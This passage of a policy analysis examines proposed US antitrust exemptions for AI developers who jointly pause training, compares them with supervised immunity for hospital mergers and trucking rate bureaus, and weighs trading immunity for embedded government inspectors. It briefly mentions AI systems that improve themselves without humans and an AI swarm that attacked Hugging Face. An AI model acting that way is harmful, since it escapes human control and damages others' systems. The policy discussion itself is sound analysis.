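The definition refers to the purpose of the "action", so a judge might focus on the terms of the pause rather than on what executives privately hoped. Developers could then defend a 90-day pause triggered by an outside test and limited to the relevant training runs more easily than an open-ended one. But the requirement of good faith suggests that what people inside the company believed also matters, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give each.

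It is also unclear what happens if four developers are sincere and the fifth is not. The exemption covers companies that coordinate for an exclusive purpose, so all five might lose it because of one company's bad motive. But each company bears its own burden of proof, which suggests that only the fifth would lose its defence. In the earlier invented example, that company could then be liable for the whole $180 million in trebled damages. The other four could not be sure they were exempt when they sent the notice, because they could not read the fifth company's messages.

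### When could the Attorney General stop a pause?

The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction against an agreement that violated antitrust law. The exemption would not prevent an injunction if the companies failed to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that the agreement was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall, even if the companies acted in good faith.

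An Attorney General could use the second ground for political purposes. One covered risk is that China will develop or use AI in a threatening way, so an Attorney General who disliked a pause could argue that it would help Chinese developers catch up. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, has testified that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk to four to six months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a three-month pause on all new models could use up half to three-quarters of that lead. The developers who paused would reply that they had stopped only some training runs, and that a model nobody could control was the greater danger.

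The Attorney General could not object to a pause just because it was too long or too costly for customers, since the bill has no equivalent of section 708's test for less anticompetitive alternatives. Suppose the five developers sincerely agreed to stop for three years when three months would have been enough. The department could argue that the extra time revealed another motive. If it failed to convince the judge, and the pause did not increase the covered risks, the agreement would stand.

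An injunction on the second ground would also leave the companies protected from damages, so subscribers would get the next model sooner but no compensation for the wait.

### How far is this from active supervision?

Congress can grant immunity on whatever terms it chooses, so the bill does not have to satisfy the four constant requirements of active supervision that the Supreme Court listed in the dentists' case. Those requirements still provide a useful measure of how much public control the bill would create:

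| Requirement | What the bill provides | What Congress would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor reviews the substance of the agreement | An official receives a notice but has no duty to assess it | A duty to examine the evidence, scope and length, and the power to demand test results |
| The supervisor can veto or change the terms | The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction on limited grounds | Power to reject or change the terms directly |
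| The supervisor actually makes a decision | Immunity does not depend on any decision | Written decisions, with reasons, on the start of a pause, any extension and the restart |
| The supervisor does not compete in the market | The Justice Department does not sell AI models | Nothing, as long as developers' staff only give advice |

The bill therefore meets only the last requirement, which means little when nobody has to supervise. It provides less control than the title insurance schemes in *Ticor*, where officials at least had the power to reject the fees.

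Adding a line about approval would not meet the other requirements. The Antitrust Division's lawyers know how cartels work, but they would need technical experts to tell them whether a model could train its successor. Congress would also have to provide for emergencies. For example, it could let developers pause immediately for 14 days while an official decided whether the pause should continue. The immunity would end on day 15 unless the official had approved a longer pause.

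Supervision would also benefit developers. Bad motives do not defeat state-action immunity when its requirements are met. With a similar federal approval, developers could show a judge the official's decision instead of proving what their executives were thinking. The U.S. Senate bill gives them more freedom at the start of a pause, but they may wait years to learn whether they were immune.

Some supporters of a pause may still prefer a notice to compulsory approval, because an administration that opposed slowing down could prevent every agreement by refusing to sign. Under the bill, it would have to go to court and prove its case to block one.

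### How the bill lost an agency veto

An earlier version, dated 18 June, would have given federal agencies more power. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed adding it to a larger bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It had much the same list of risks and also required only a notice before a delay. But the notice would have gone to the FTC as well as the Attorney General, and either could have removed the immunity.

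To object, an agency had to determine that the companies were not acting in good faith or were "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The agency could therefore have objected to a sincere pause because it was too broad or too long. Latta's text did not require the agency to convince a judge first, although it would have needed a court order to make the companies stop. Once the immunity ended, subscribers could presumably have sued for treble damages.

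This comes closer to supervision, but no official would have had to review anything, and the companies would still have been immune if the agencies said nothing. The amendment also set no deadline for a determination. An agency could have objected on day 60 of a 90-day pause, and the amendment did not specify whether the companies would then be liable for the first 59 days. Developers had good reason to dislike that uncertainty. The July bill removed it by dropping the agencies' power to decide, but a deadline and a rule against retroactive liability would also have worked.

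The July bill also widened the protection for delays. Latta's amendment covered exchanging information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for a delay, which left some doubt about whether it covered the resulting agreement. The July text expressly covers the agreement. The bill is narrower in other respects. Its item on infrastructure no longer mentions national economic security, and it requires a "substantial" rather than a "reasonable" risk when AI improves itself.

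Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, led the House version of the July bill. Five more Republicans and two more Democrats had joined them by the time it was introduced, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). Google was the only frontier developer among the 14 organisations that endorsed the bill. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, also endorsed it.

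The sponsors mostly emphasized Chinese theft and distillation. Schiff's office described the second exemption as covering delays in deploying "high-risk AI models", but the bill's text also covers training and has no separate test for which models are high-risk. None of the endorsements that the two senators' offices quoted mentions stopping or delaying training. Broad support for the bill is therefore weak evidence of support for a coordinated pause.

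Senators also tried to use the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year, before later negotiations. A short provision in such a large bill can become law with little separate debate. Passing an exemption this way would be easier to defend for threat sharing than for joint limits on output.

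Congress had not enacted an exemption by early December 2026, so developers could not yet rely on any of these texts.

### The case for acting quickly

The fullest defence of the July bill comes from Schnabel and Crane. They are not neutral, because they drafted a similar proposal in 2025 through the Law Reform Institute, which Tim Schnabel heads and which advised the July bill's sponsors. They argue that dangerous capabilities appear too quickly for existing legal procedures. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models needs to call the other companies at once, but an in-house lawyer may take weeks to decide whether the call is safe. Getting an opinion from the Justice Department or the FTC often takes months.

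Their best evidence is Meserole's testimony about distillation. Meserole said that the Frontier Model Forum's members had to be careful under antitrust law even when discussing how to identify these attacks, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Meserole identified a specific discussion that legal concerns prevented, which is stronger evidence than a general complaint about uncertainty. The testimony also suggests that the cooperation Bloomberg reported in April was fairly limited. Meserole represents the companies that would benefit from an exemption, but they would be unlikely to neglect such an obvious commercial threat without a reason.

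Schnabel and Crane also use distillation to argue for the second exemption. A developer can make a new model harder to copy by first releasing it only to trusted customers. But if a rival sells a comparable model to everyone, Chinese developers can copy that one instead. So the restriction works only if the companies coordinate it, and a court might treat a coordinated restriction as an illegal limit on output.

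The other example concerns government testing. An executive order asks developers to give the government voluntary access to new models for 30 days before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time but fear falling behind a rival that does not. Under the bill, they could all agree to wait longer.

Both examples involve short delays with a clear security benefit, and they make a good case for protecting some agreements as well as conversations. They are a much weaker case for an exemption that covers any limit on training, however long, without requiring approval. An agreement to lengthen government testing would already involve officials, so asking one of them to approve it would add little delay.

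The argument about speed is strongest for information sharing, where a few hours can matter and the harm to competition is usually small. It is weaker for a pause, because a developer can stop immediately on its own and officials can review a proposed trigger in advance. The Justice Department's quick letter to the medical distributors also shows that review does not have to take months.

Schnabel and Crane think abuse is highly unlikely because companies would have to prove their purpose and would remain fully liable for anything outside the exemption. The threat of liability is real, but it depends on somebody discovering the abuse, which is less likely when the notice is secret and nobody has to examine it.

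### What did Amodei ask for?

In his September essay, Amodei describes a larger plan than the July bill's but asks for less legal protection. The plan includes shared limits on the pace of AI progress, but he asks for an antitrust waiver that covers only certain safety conversations. Taken literally, the waiver would not protect an agreement to limit progress, whereas the bill would. Amodei's plan therefore needs either a broader waiver or a law that imposes the limits.

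According to Stan, Amodei wrote in the essay that government mediation would help. Constantin reports that the essay did not make it a requirement. A mediator helps companies reach an agreement but has no power to reject it, so mediation would not amount to active supervision, even if an official attended every meeting.

The plan does include another kind of outside scrutiny. Evaluators from organisations such as METR, an independent group that tests AI models, would work inside each company and check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Amodei called this the key to verifying any promise to slow down and wanted governments to require it of other developers. The evaluators could tell an official whether a company had stopped a training run, but they would have no authority to decide whether the companies should have agreed to stop.

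The essay's two main reasons for slowing down match risks the bill covers. AI that builds its successors corresponds to the fifth covered risk, and the swarm that attacked Hugging Face corresponds to the fourth. But the essay also counts serious economic disruption among the dangers of AI and welcomes the time that pacing would give the public to deliberate, and neither is a covered risk. If Anthropic joined a pause partly for those reasons, it might fail the exclusive-purpose test. Plaintiffs would also quote Amodei's remark that developers could gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

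### What can the antitrust agencies do without Congress?

The Justice Department and the FTC could reduce some of the uncertainty themselves. Their February 2026 inquiry is meant to lead to new guidelines on competitor collaboration. The agencies advised companies to consult the statutes and court decisions in the meantime, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. They are focusing particularly on emerging technologies and data sharing in the inquiry, ProMarket reports.

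Several organisations used it to ask for guidance on AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute devoted its comment to safety and security collaboration, and Schnabel and Crane list similar requests from the research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and others. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, argued that the worst effects of legal doubt are hard to see because companies narrow, delay or abandon projects before anyone can challenge them. This is probably true of some projects, but the center's AI example, the 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, is weak evidence for it.

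The comments that support collaboration do not always support a pause. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that cooperation in AI can help competition. But it proposed that the agencies ask whether an agreement is likely to harm consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. A coordinated pause restricts output on purpose, and its critics would say it also suppresses innovation.

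Guidance on research and threat sharing seems most achievable. Lawfare suggests the agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. They could also issue a statement like their 2014 one on sharing cyber-threat information. The Trump administration said in April 2026 that it would help companies coordinate against distillation, so a statement on that subject would fit its existing policy.

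Schnabel and Crane wrote that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by early August. They noted that the cybersecurity statement came out in April 2014 and that Congress took another 20 months to turn it into an exemption that bound private plaintiffs. If the agencies published AI guidance in January 2027 and Congress again took 20 months, a binding exemption would arrive in September 2028.

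## How has supervised immunity worked in other industries?

State officials have sometimes held prices down at companies with antitrust immunity, but companies have found ways around the rules and often persuaded legislators to end the supervision. The best evidence comes from hospitals. Since the 1990s, several states have let competing hospitals merge under a certificate of public advantage (COPA), which protects the merger from antitrust law in return for continuing state supervision. The oldest of these mergers took place about thirty years ago, so economists can compare the merged hospitals' prices with those of similar hospitals elsewhere.

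### What do hospitals promise in return?

Hospitals apply for a certificate of public advantage (COPA) when their merger would otherwise break antitrust law. The state health department, often with the attorney general, decides whether the likely benefits outweigh the loss of competition. If it approves, it sets conditions and must supervise the merged hospital while the certificate lasts. *FTC Policy Perspectives on Certificates of Public Advantage* (FTC staff, 2022) counts ten approved COPAs, seven of them for mergers between the only two general hospitals in an area.

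The hospitals usually promise to limit prices or profits, maintain quality and spend part of their savings on local health. Officials check their accounts, quality figures and some of their dealings with insurers.

When a COPA ends, the hospitals stay merged but the state no longer supervises them. FTC staff say that an antitrust case is impractical so long after a merger, so the area is left with an unsupervised monopoly.

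### Prices during and after supervision

Economists have studied several COPAs by comparing what the merged hospital and similar hospitals received for treating non-Medicare inpatients. The table gives the merged hospital's price changes relative to the similar hospitals, as FTC staff summarise them.

| Hospital | What the state limited | During supervision | After supervision ended |
|---|---|---|---|
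| Mission Health, North Carolina | Profit margin and average cost | Up at least 20% in one study, 25% on average in another | Up another 38% |
| Benefis Health, Montana | Revenue from patients | Little difference | Up at least 20% |
| Southern Maine Medical Center | Profit margin | Up 8% to 13%, not statistically significant | Up almost 50% |
| Maine Medical Center, same owner | Nothing | Up 38% | Up 62% |

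Mission was the only general hospital system in Asheville after its two hospitals merged fully in 1998. The state capped Mission's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, at the average for comparable hospitals, and capped its average cost per patient in a similar way. At the FTC's 2019 workshop on COPAs, agency economist Lien Tran presented a study with Rena Schwarz that compared Mission's prices in 1996–1998 and 1999–2008 with those of 7 to 18 hospitals of similar size.

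A hospital with a capped margin can still raise its prices if its costs rise. Suppose it spends $95 on a treatment and charges $100, a 5% margin. If its costs rise to $114, it can charge $120, 20% more than before, and still report a 5% margin. The cost cap was supposed to prevent this, but two economists who reviewed the scheme in 2011 warned that Mission had an incentive to get around the caps by buying facilities, adding services or manipulating its average cost.

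The state had some reason to think its rules were working. A consultant compared Mission with ten large hospitals and concluded that Mission was complying. In preliminary results from FTC (2019) workshop slides, Tran and Schwarz found a price rise of similar size using the state's comparison group, but it was not statistically significant. Some hospitals in that group had taken part in local mergers and may have been raising their own prices. A supervisor could therefore study accurate figures and see no clear problem.

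Mission lobbied against the COPA law, and the legislature repealed it in 2015. The later price rise came before the for-profit company HCA bought Mission in 2019, so HCA's ownership did not cause it. Officials had approved the COPA partly to keep for-profit companies out. Private lawsuits have not so far made up for the loss of state supervision. A North Carolina judge has refused to let a suit accusing HCA of anticompetitive practices proceed as a class action, according to North Carolina Health News' *Antitrust lawsuit against Mission, HCA hits roadblock* (2026).

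Montana designed its price rule better. It estimated what Benefis, the merged hospital in Great Falls, would spend if it ran efficiently, and capped patient revenue at about 6% above that, so Benefis could not raise the cap simply by spending more. The economist Christopher Garmon compared Benefis with four hospitals in Billings and Missoula, cities that each had two competing hospitals, and found that its prices closely followed theirs while the COPA lasted.

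In 2006 the state reviewed the COPA and decided to continue it. Benefis lobbied the legislature, which in 2007 limited COPAs to ten years despite the attorney general's objections. Prices then rose about 20% above the trend in Billings and Missoula, and about 33% above the trend in two-hospital cities in other states. Benefis's chief executive said he had not seen such increases. Garmon had no data on quality and could not fully examine outpatient prices, so the COPA may have worked less well than inpatient prices suggest.

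Under a certificate of public advantage (COPA), Maine regulated the smaller hospital that MaineHealth acquired in 2009 but not the company's main hospital, about 20 miles away. Prices at the main hospital rose sharply while the COPA was in force. The COPA expired after six years, as the law required, and quality at the acquired hospital then fell on most measures.

In *Certificates of Public Advantage and Hospital Mergers*, Garmon and Bhatt (2022) studied these three mergers and one in South Carolina. They concluded that well-designed supervision can control prices, but that two of the four schemes let the hospitals evade it. In South Carolina, prices rose no faster than at comparable hospitals, but the merged hospitals still had local competitors, so it is unclear how much of this was due to supervision.

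### Did supervised hospitals cut quality instead?

A hospital that cannot raise its price can still spend less on each patient. Chun, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Substitutes for Federal Antitrust*, use a simple model to explain why a merger makes this more likely. If the price is capped, the amount a profit-maximising hospital spends on quality for each patient is

e ÷ (1 + e) × (price cap − basic cost)

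where e is the percentage by which patient numbers rise when quality improves by 1%. Suppose the cap is $10,000, basic treatment costs $8,000 and e is 1. The hospital spends $1,000 on quality. After a merger, patients have fewer places to go, so they respond less to quality. If e falls to 0.5, the hospital spends only $667. If the state then lowers the cap to $9,500, spending on quality falls to $500.

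To test this, Chun and colleagues compared seven COPA mergers with 44 mergers that no state had regulated. They gave more weight to unregulated mergers that had reduced competition about as much as the COPA mergers had, and followed each hospital from six years before its merger to four years after. Relative to prices at hospitals that did not merge, prices fell 7.3% after COPA mergers and rose 6% after the others.

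The 30-day death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points after COPA mergers, from an average of 13.8%, and by 0.5 points after unregulated mergers. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant for overall mortality, but it was for heart attacks and heart failure. In the half of the sample where mergers reduced competition most, prices at COPA hospitals grew 11.1 points less and mortality rose 0.5 points more. The COPA hospitals whose prices grew least also tended to have the largest increases in mortality, as the model predicts.

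The mortality result is less certain than the price result. The quality data begin in 2008, ten years after the South Carolina merger, so they cannot show how mortality changed after it. Four of the other mergers took place between 2018 and 2020, so much of their follow-up period falls during the pandemic. The study also leaves out Mission and Benefis because they merged too early.

Chun and colleagues estimate that COPAs save $551 million a year in hospital spending but cost $575 million a year in lost lives. The two figures are so close that a slightly lower value for a life would reverse the result. They also compare supervised mergers with unsupervised ones, but without a COPA, the FTC would usually try to stop the merger. The comparison with hospitals that never merged is therefore more useful, and it suggests that patients paid less but faced a higher risk of dying.

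### Ballad Health

The largest test of close supervision is under way at Ballad Health, which formed in 2018 when the two main hospital systems in north-eastern Tennessee and south-western Virginia merged with both states' approval. Ballad agreed to limit its prices and to spend $308 million over ten years on six programmes, including mental health and rural care. Only spending above its earlier level counts, so Ballad cannot meet the target by relabelling existing spending.

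Virginia alone set 49 conditions on Ballad Health. Two full-time employees work only on supervising them, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Virginia State Health Commissioner's Annual Decision Regarding the Ballad Health Cooperative Agreement* (2026). A panel of experts advises the state on quality, but Ballad's own medical and financial chiefs sit on it. A council of officials from several state agencies stopped meeting during the pandemic and did not resume until December 2024.

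The states depend heavily on Ballad for information. Ballad tests its own compliance with the price limits each year and sends the results to Tennessee's monitor. Both states' monitors reviewed the test for the year to June 2025 and found that Ballad had complied. This means prices stayed within the agreed limits, but not that they were as low as competition would have made them.

The record on quality is mixed:

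| Measure | 2017, before the merger | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure ulcer rate | 1.07 | 0.18 |
| Infection rate after colon surgery | 2.13 | 3.17 |
| Infection rate after hysterectomy | 0.71 | 2.02 |
| Patients who would recommend the hospital | 73.7% | 60.5% |

Seven of the 17 quality measures that Virginia tracks were worse than before the merger, although five of those seven had improved over the previous year. The patient survey figures come from the Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate of Public Advantage Department Annual Report* (2026), whose other data are more favourable. Adult hospital stays that good outpatient care might have prevented fell from 25.6 per 1,000 people in 2017 to 20.0 in 2024.

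Both states decided in spring 2026 that the merger still benefited the public. Virginia has reached that conclusion in all seven of its annual decisions. Tennessee gave Ballad no numerical score this time because it had changed the scoring system halfway through the year. The new system raises the weight of quality from 20% to 40%, and scoring resumes with the following year.

Officials have often adjusted Ballad's obligations. For years, Virginia waived the requirement that Ballad provide a set amount of free or reduced-price care, because more patients had gained public insurance and fewer needed charity. In the latest year Virginia adopted a new definition of charity care, and Ballad exceeded the requirement by 44.8%. The change was reasonable, and Ballad would have met the new standard in the two previous years. But Ballad is the region's only provider of acute hospital care, so neither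 state can easily punish it without risking harm to patients, and both have good reason to keep renegotiating its obligations.

#### How the hospitals and states reply

Ballad's main defence is that one of the region's hospitals had closed before the merger and others faced financial difficulty (Ballad Health, 2022). Virginia credits Ballad with reopening the closed hospital, in Lee County. It also says that Ballad's central command helped the region respond when Hurricane Helene destroyed one hospital and forced four other facilities to suspend services in September 2024. A hospital consultant at the FTC's workshop argued more generally that a merger can help a struggling hospital and a healthy one manage a complex transition and reduce duplication, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2019).

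FTC staff reply that a hospital with no other way to survive does not need a COPA, because the agency is unlikely to challenge its merger. They say the hospitals in the last four COPA mergers they investigated, including Ballad, had enough money to continue independently. Even after the merger, a Virginia health commission considers two of Ballad's rural hospitals at risk of closure, according to Electric 94.9's *Two rural Ballad Health hospitals at risk of closure* (2026).

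Observing Ballad alone cannot settle this dispute. The Virginia Department of Health concedes that nobody can know what would have happened without the merger, but thinks that neither system would likely have improved its finances or quality.

### When truckers set rates together

The federal government ran a similar experiment with trucking companies for much longer. In 1948, Congress passed the Reed-Bulwinkle Act over President Truman's veto, giving antitrust immunity to groups of carriers that set rates together. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal transport regulator, had to approve each group's agreement. Members voted on rates in private "rate bureaus" like those in the *Southern Motor Carriers* case, and the bureaus filed the results with the commission. Each member kept the right to file a different rate.

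The ICC could suspend a proposed rate and investigate it, but it received far more filings than its staff could examine, and most took effect without an investigation. It examined general increases more closely, relying largely on cost figures from the carriers and asking what share of their revenue went to operating costs. Higher costs could therefore justify higher rates, which gave truckers the same opportunity that Mission later had.

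Congress loosened the system in 1980 with the Motor Carrier Act, which made it easier to start a trucking company and gave carriers more freedom to cut prices. Bureaus later lost their immunity for most votes on individual carriers' rates. The economist Thomas Gale Moore reported that rates for full truckloads fell by about 25% after inflation between 1977 and 1982, a period that began just before the ICC itself started to relax its rules. Workers had shared in the gains from high rates. Nancy Rose, another economist, found that unionised drivers earned about 50% more than non-union drivers under regulation, and that the gap fell below 30% afterwards.

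These studies cannot isolate the effect of antitrust immunity, because new competitors entered the market at the same time and a recession reduced demand. An earlier change was not confounded by a recession. In the 1950s, courts ruled that poultry was exempt from the ICC's trucking rules, and the Department of Agriculture found that the cost of carrying it fell by about a third. But this ruling also ended collective rates and limits on entry at the same time.

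Congress abolished the ICC at the end of 1995, and carriers no longer had to file most rates with the government. But the bureaus kept some of their antitrust immunity and could still agree on general rate changes until the ICC's successor withdrew that immunity, effective at the start of 2008.

### What carries over to AI?

AI supervisors would probably depend even more on the companies they supervise. A state can check a hospital's prices against insurers' records, but the test results for an unreleased model may exist only inside the company that built it. An outside evaluator, as in the earlier example, would reduce this dependence. Mission's case also suggests that officials should decide what to compare the results with before seeing them.

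A pause could also push risky work into areas the agreement does not cover, as happened with prices at MaineHealth's main hospital. If developers agreed to stop large training runs, they might put more effort into improving existing models or split the work into several smaller runs. The supervisor would need to watch each company as a whole and know which changes outside the agreement could produce the same dangerous capability.

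Supervisors can also lose resources soon after they approve a hospital merger. After West Virginia approved a COPA in 2016, its legislature halved the supervising agency's funding and removed the board members who had made the decision. The COPA stayed in force. For AI, a statute could make immunity lapse if the agency missed a scheduled decision, which would give developers a reason to want a working supervisor. The deadline would have to be public, or companies could lose their protection without knowing it.

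Withdrawing immunity would be a more credible threat against AI developers than against hospitals. If an official ended a 90-day pause, the companies could go back to competing the next day, whereas a state cannot easily separate two hospitals that have shared staff and buildings for years. But if one developer withheld a document, an official who believed a model was dangerous would hesitate to end the whole pause, so fining that developer would be more useful.

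#### Where does the comparison break down?

A short pause gives the companies less time to wear down their supervisor. Benefis took about a decade to escape its COPA and Mission took about two decades, while a 90-day pause would end before most legislatures could act. Some effects would outlast the pause, because developers cannot forget what they learn about one another's models and a small company might not survive the delay. The hospital evidence is more relevant to a permanent limit on the pace of AI progress, like the one Amodei proposes, because officials would have to supervise it for years.

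An AI supervisor would also have to work much faster. Virginia published its decision on Ballad more than ten months after the end of the year it covered, which would be far too late for a 90-day pause.

The largest difference between supervising hospitals and supervising AI developers is what the supervisor can measure. Economists found the price increases at Mission and Benefis by comparing them with other hospitals. If five developers pause and no catastrophe follows, officials will not know whether the pause prevented one or whether the model was never that dangerous. They can check that the training runs stopped and that a new safeguard passes its test. But the developers could defend almost any extension by claiming that the pause had prevented a disaster, and officials would have no prices or death rates to check that claim against. It would therefore help to require the developers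 to state, before a pause begins, which test result would end it.

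## Could immunity be the price of government oversight inside AI companies?

Offering immunity could probably get the government access to some AI companies, but mainly to those that already want to slow down together. A developer with no interest in a joint pause would gain little from immunity, so it would have little reason to let inspectors in. If Congress wants access to every frontier developer, it will have to require it by law. Immunity would then matter only for agreements that go beyond what the law requires.

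By late 2026, members of Congress had proposed both immunity and government oversight, but separately. The bill from Senators Schiff and Banks would give developers immunity for a joint delay and require only a notice in return. Other proposals, including one from Schiff, would give officials access to the companies or power over their models.

### What would each side give?

Under the exchange, a statute would protect developers from private suits over a safety agreement once an official had approved it. In return, the developers would give that official four things:

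- Evaluation results, which show whether the danger behind a proposed pause is real.
- Training plans, which show what the pause would stop and which company would gain most from the delay.
- Compute records (logs of which chips each company used and for how long), which help to show whether the training runs stopped.
- Space for government staff on site, who can notice what the records miss.

In the example of five developers and a 90-day pause, suppose that on day 20 one company's compute records show thousands of chips still running at full load. The chips might be training a new model in breach of the agreement, or answering customers' questions with an old one. An inspector working on site could probably find out in an afternoon. An official who had only the records might need weeks of correspondence with the company, and by then the other four developers might have resumed training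 because they no longer trusted the fifth.

Active supervision suits this bargain because the immunity lasts only as long as the review. A company keeps an ordinary licence until the government revokes it, so it can gain by hiding problems. To rely on supervised immunity, it has to prove in court that an official reviewed and approved its agreement, and the official has nothing to approve if the company withholds its test results. The company also has a reason to want a well-staffed agency, since it could lose its immunity if an official neglects the review.

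But this leverage exists only while the companies have an agreement to protect. Once a pause ended, a developer could stop admitting inspectors and lose nothing. A statute could prevent this by requiring every company that accepts immunity to admit inspectors for a fixed period, say two years, whether or not it was pausing. That would make the exchange more valuable to the government but less attractive to the companies.

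Only Congress could make this offer at the federal level. A state legislature could make it too if Feldman and colleagues are right about the states' authority, though it could offer less protection.

### Would any company accept?

For a company that does want a joint pause, the legal risk and the cost of inspection could be similar. In the earlier invented example, a three-month delay exposed the developers to $180 million in trebled damages. Suppose five developers take part and expect to split any damages equally, their lawyers see a 25% chance of losing, and each company pays for 20 inspectors.

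- Expected damages per company: $180 million × 25% ÷ 5 = $9 million
- Inspectors per company: 20 × $400,000 = $8 million a year

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the salary is roughly what Anthropic advertises for entry-level staff. On these figures, a company that expects one joint pause a year gains slightly from the bargain. If the chance of losing is only 10%, expected damages fall to $3.6 million, less than half the cost of inspection.

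Both figures leave out the larger risks. Without immunity, one defendant might have to pay the whole $180 million, or a judge might forbid the pause altogether. Under oversight, an inspector might leak a training method worth far more than $8 million, or record a safety failure that an injured person's lawyer later obtains. A careful company might accept the risks of oversight, but a careless company, which the government most needs to inspect, probably would not.

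A company that plans no joint pause expects no antitrust damages from one. Meta's chief executive wants no part in a coordinated slowdown, so immunity offers Meta almost nothing. Trading immunity for oversight would therefore put inspectors mostly in companies that had volunteered to be cautious. Amodei's argument against relying on self-regulation also applies to this trade. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning in November that a single company's defection could endanger the public, however careful most of its rivals were.

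Some companies that see no need to pause now might still accept inspection to keep the option of pausing if they suddenly have to. Officials who had spent a year inside a company could judge an alarming test result in days, which would not be possible for officials who had never seen its models. A statute could therefore promise quick decisions only to companies already under inspection.

The government could also offer protection for other joint work, such as testing unreleased models. This is unlikely to persuade many companies to accept oversight, because this work carries less legal risk and they already cooperate on it without immunity.

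Officials may not want to grant immunity in exchange for access that some companies are giving without it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and nobody promised it immunity for that. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

Voluntary access is weaker, however. Karpf points out that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also quotes a critic who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The government would offer immunity in exchange for access that a company could not withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

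### Would a legal limit make immunity unnecessary?

Direct regulation would remove most of the need to trade immunity for oversight because, as Felstead argues, companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. If a regulator ordered all five developers to stop the same training runs for 90 days, their subscribers would wait as long for a better model as they would under a private pause, but would have no agreement to challenge.

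An order also binds developers that would never have joined an agreement. Former FTC chair Lina Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

#### What Amodei proposed in November

Amodei has moved in this direction too. The September essay asked for a waiver so that companies could discuss safety. The November essay set out five principles for legislation, and none of them is an antitrust waiver. Stanton reports them as follows:

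1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access".
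4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
5. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic already follows a milder version of the fourth principle. It waits 14 days after training a model before using that model for research on future models. It also moved the training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It made both decisions alone, so it needed no immunity.

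Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The difference between that and Anthropic's own waiting period may indicate how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too. The comparison is rough because the legal period would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, while Anthropic's own covers every model it trains.

#### What the three proposals in Congress would do

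Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Their main provisions would regulate each company separately and do not include an antitrust exemption.

| Proposal | Notable powers | What developers might still want to agree on |
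|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Pauses before the law takes full effect, or stricter limits than the government sets |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Pauses in training, or delays to models that the regulator has approved |
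| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Common safety standards, and most kinds of pause |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to making immunity unnecessary. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, long enough for six 90-day pauses. The Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would give developers a financial reason to protect people who are not their customers, and the lack of such a reason is one of the better arguments for a joint pause.

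The MONITOR Act would leave more room for agreements. Suppose the regulator approves five new models, but the developers worry about something the tests did not cover and agree to hold the models back for another 60 days. The law did not require this delay, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies as usual.

Schiff has sponsored both an immunity that needs no approval and a system for approving releases. Congress could connect the two by granting immunity for a joint delay only once the new regulator approves the delay.

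Immunity would still have some use under mandates, because developers often learn of a new danger first and no statute can list every danger in advance. But the government would no longer have to offer immunity in exchange for access, because its staff would already be inside the companies. They could use what they knew to judge any agreement that went beyond the legal minimum.

#### Would compliance excuse everything?

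The exchange would remove some customers' right to sue, which is in some tension with what Amodei says about liability elsewhere in the November essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a passage arguing that AI companies should remain liable when they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, strongly agrees.

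A subscriber could reasonably ask why official approval should protect the companies from an antitrust suit if it doesn't protect them from a suit by someone a model injures. The best answer is that the injured person is complaining about harm the regulator was trying to prevent, while a subscriber who waits longer for a new model is complaining about a delay the regulator approved. This distinction holds only if the regulator actually considered how the delay would harm subscribers.

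#### Which is easier to pass?

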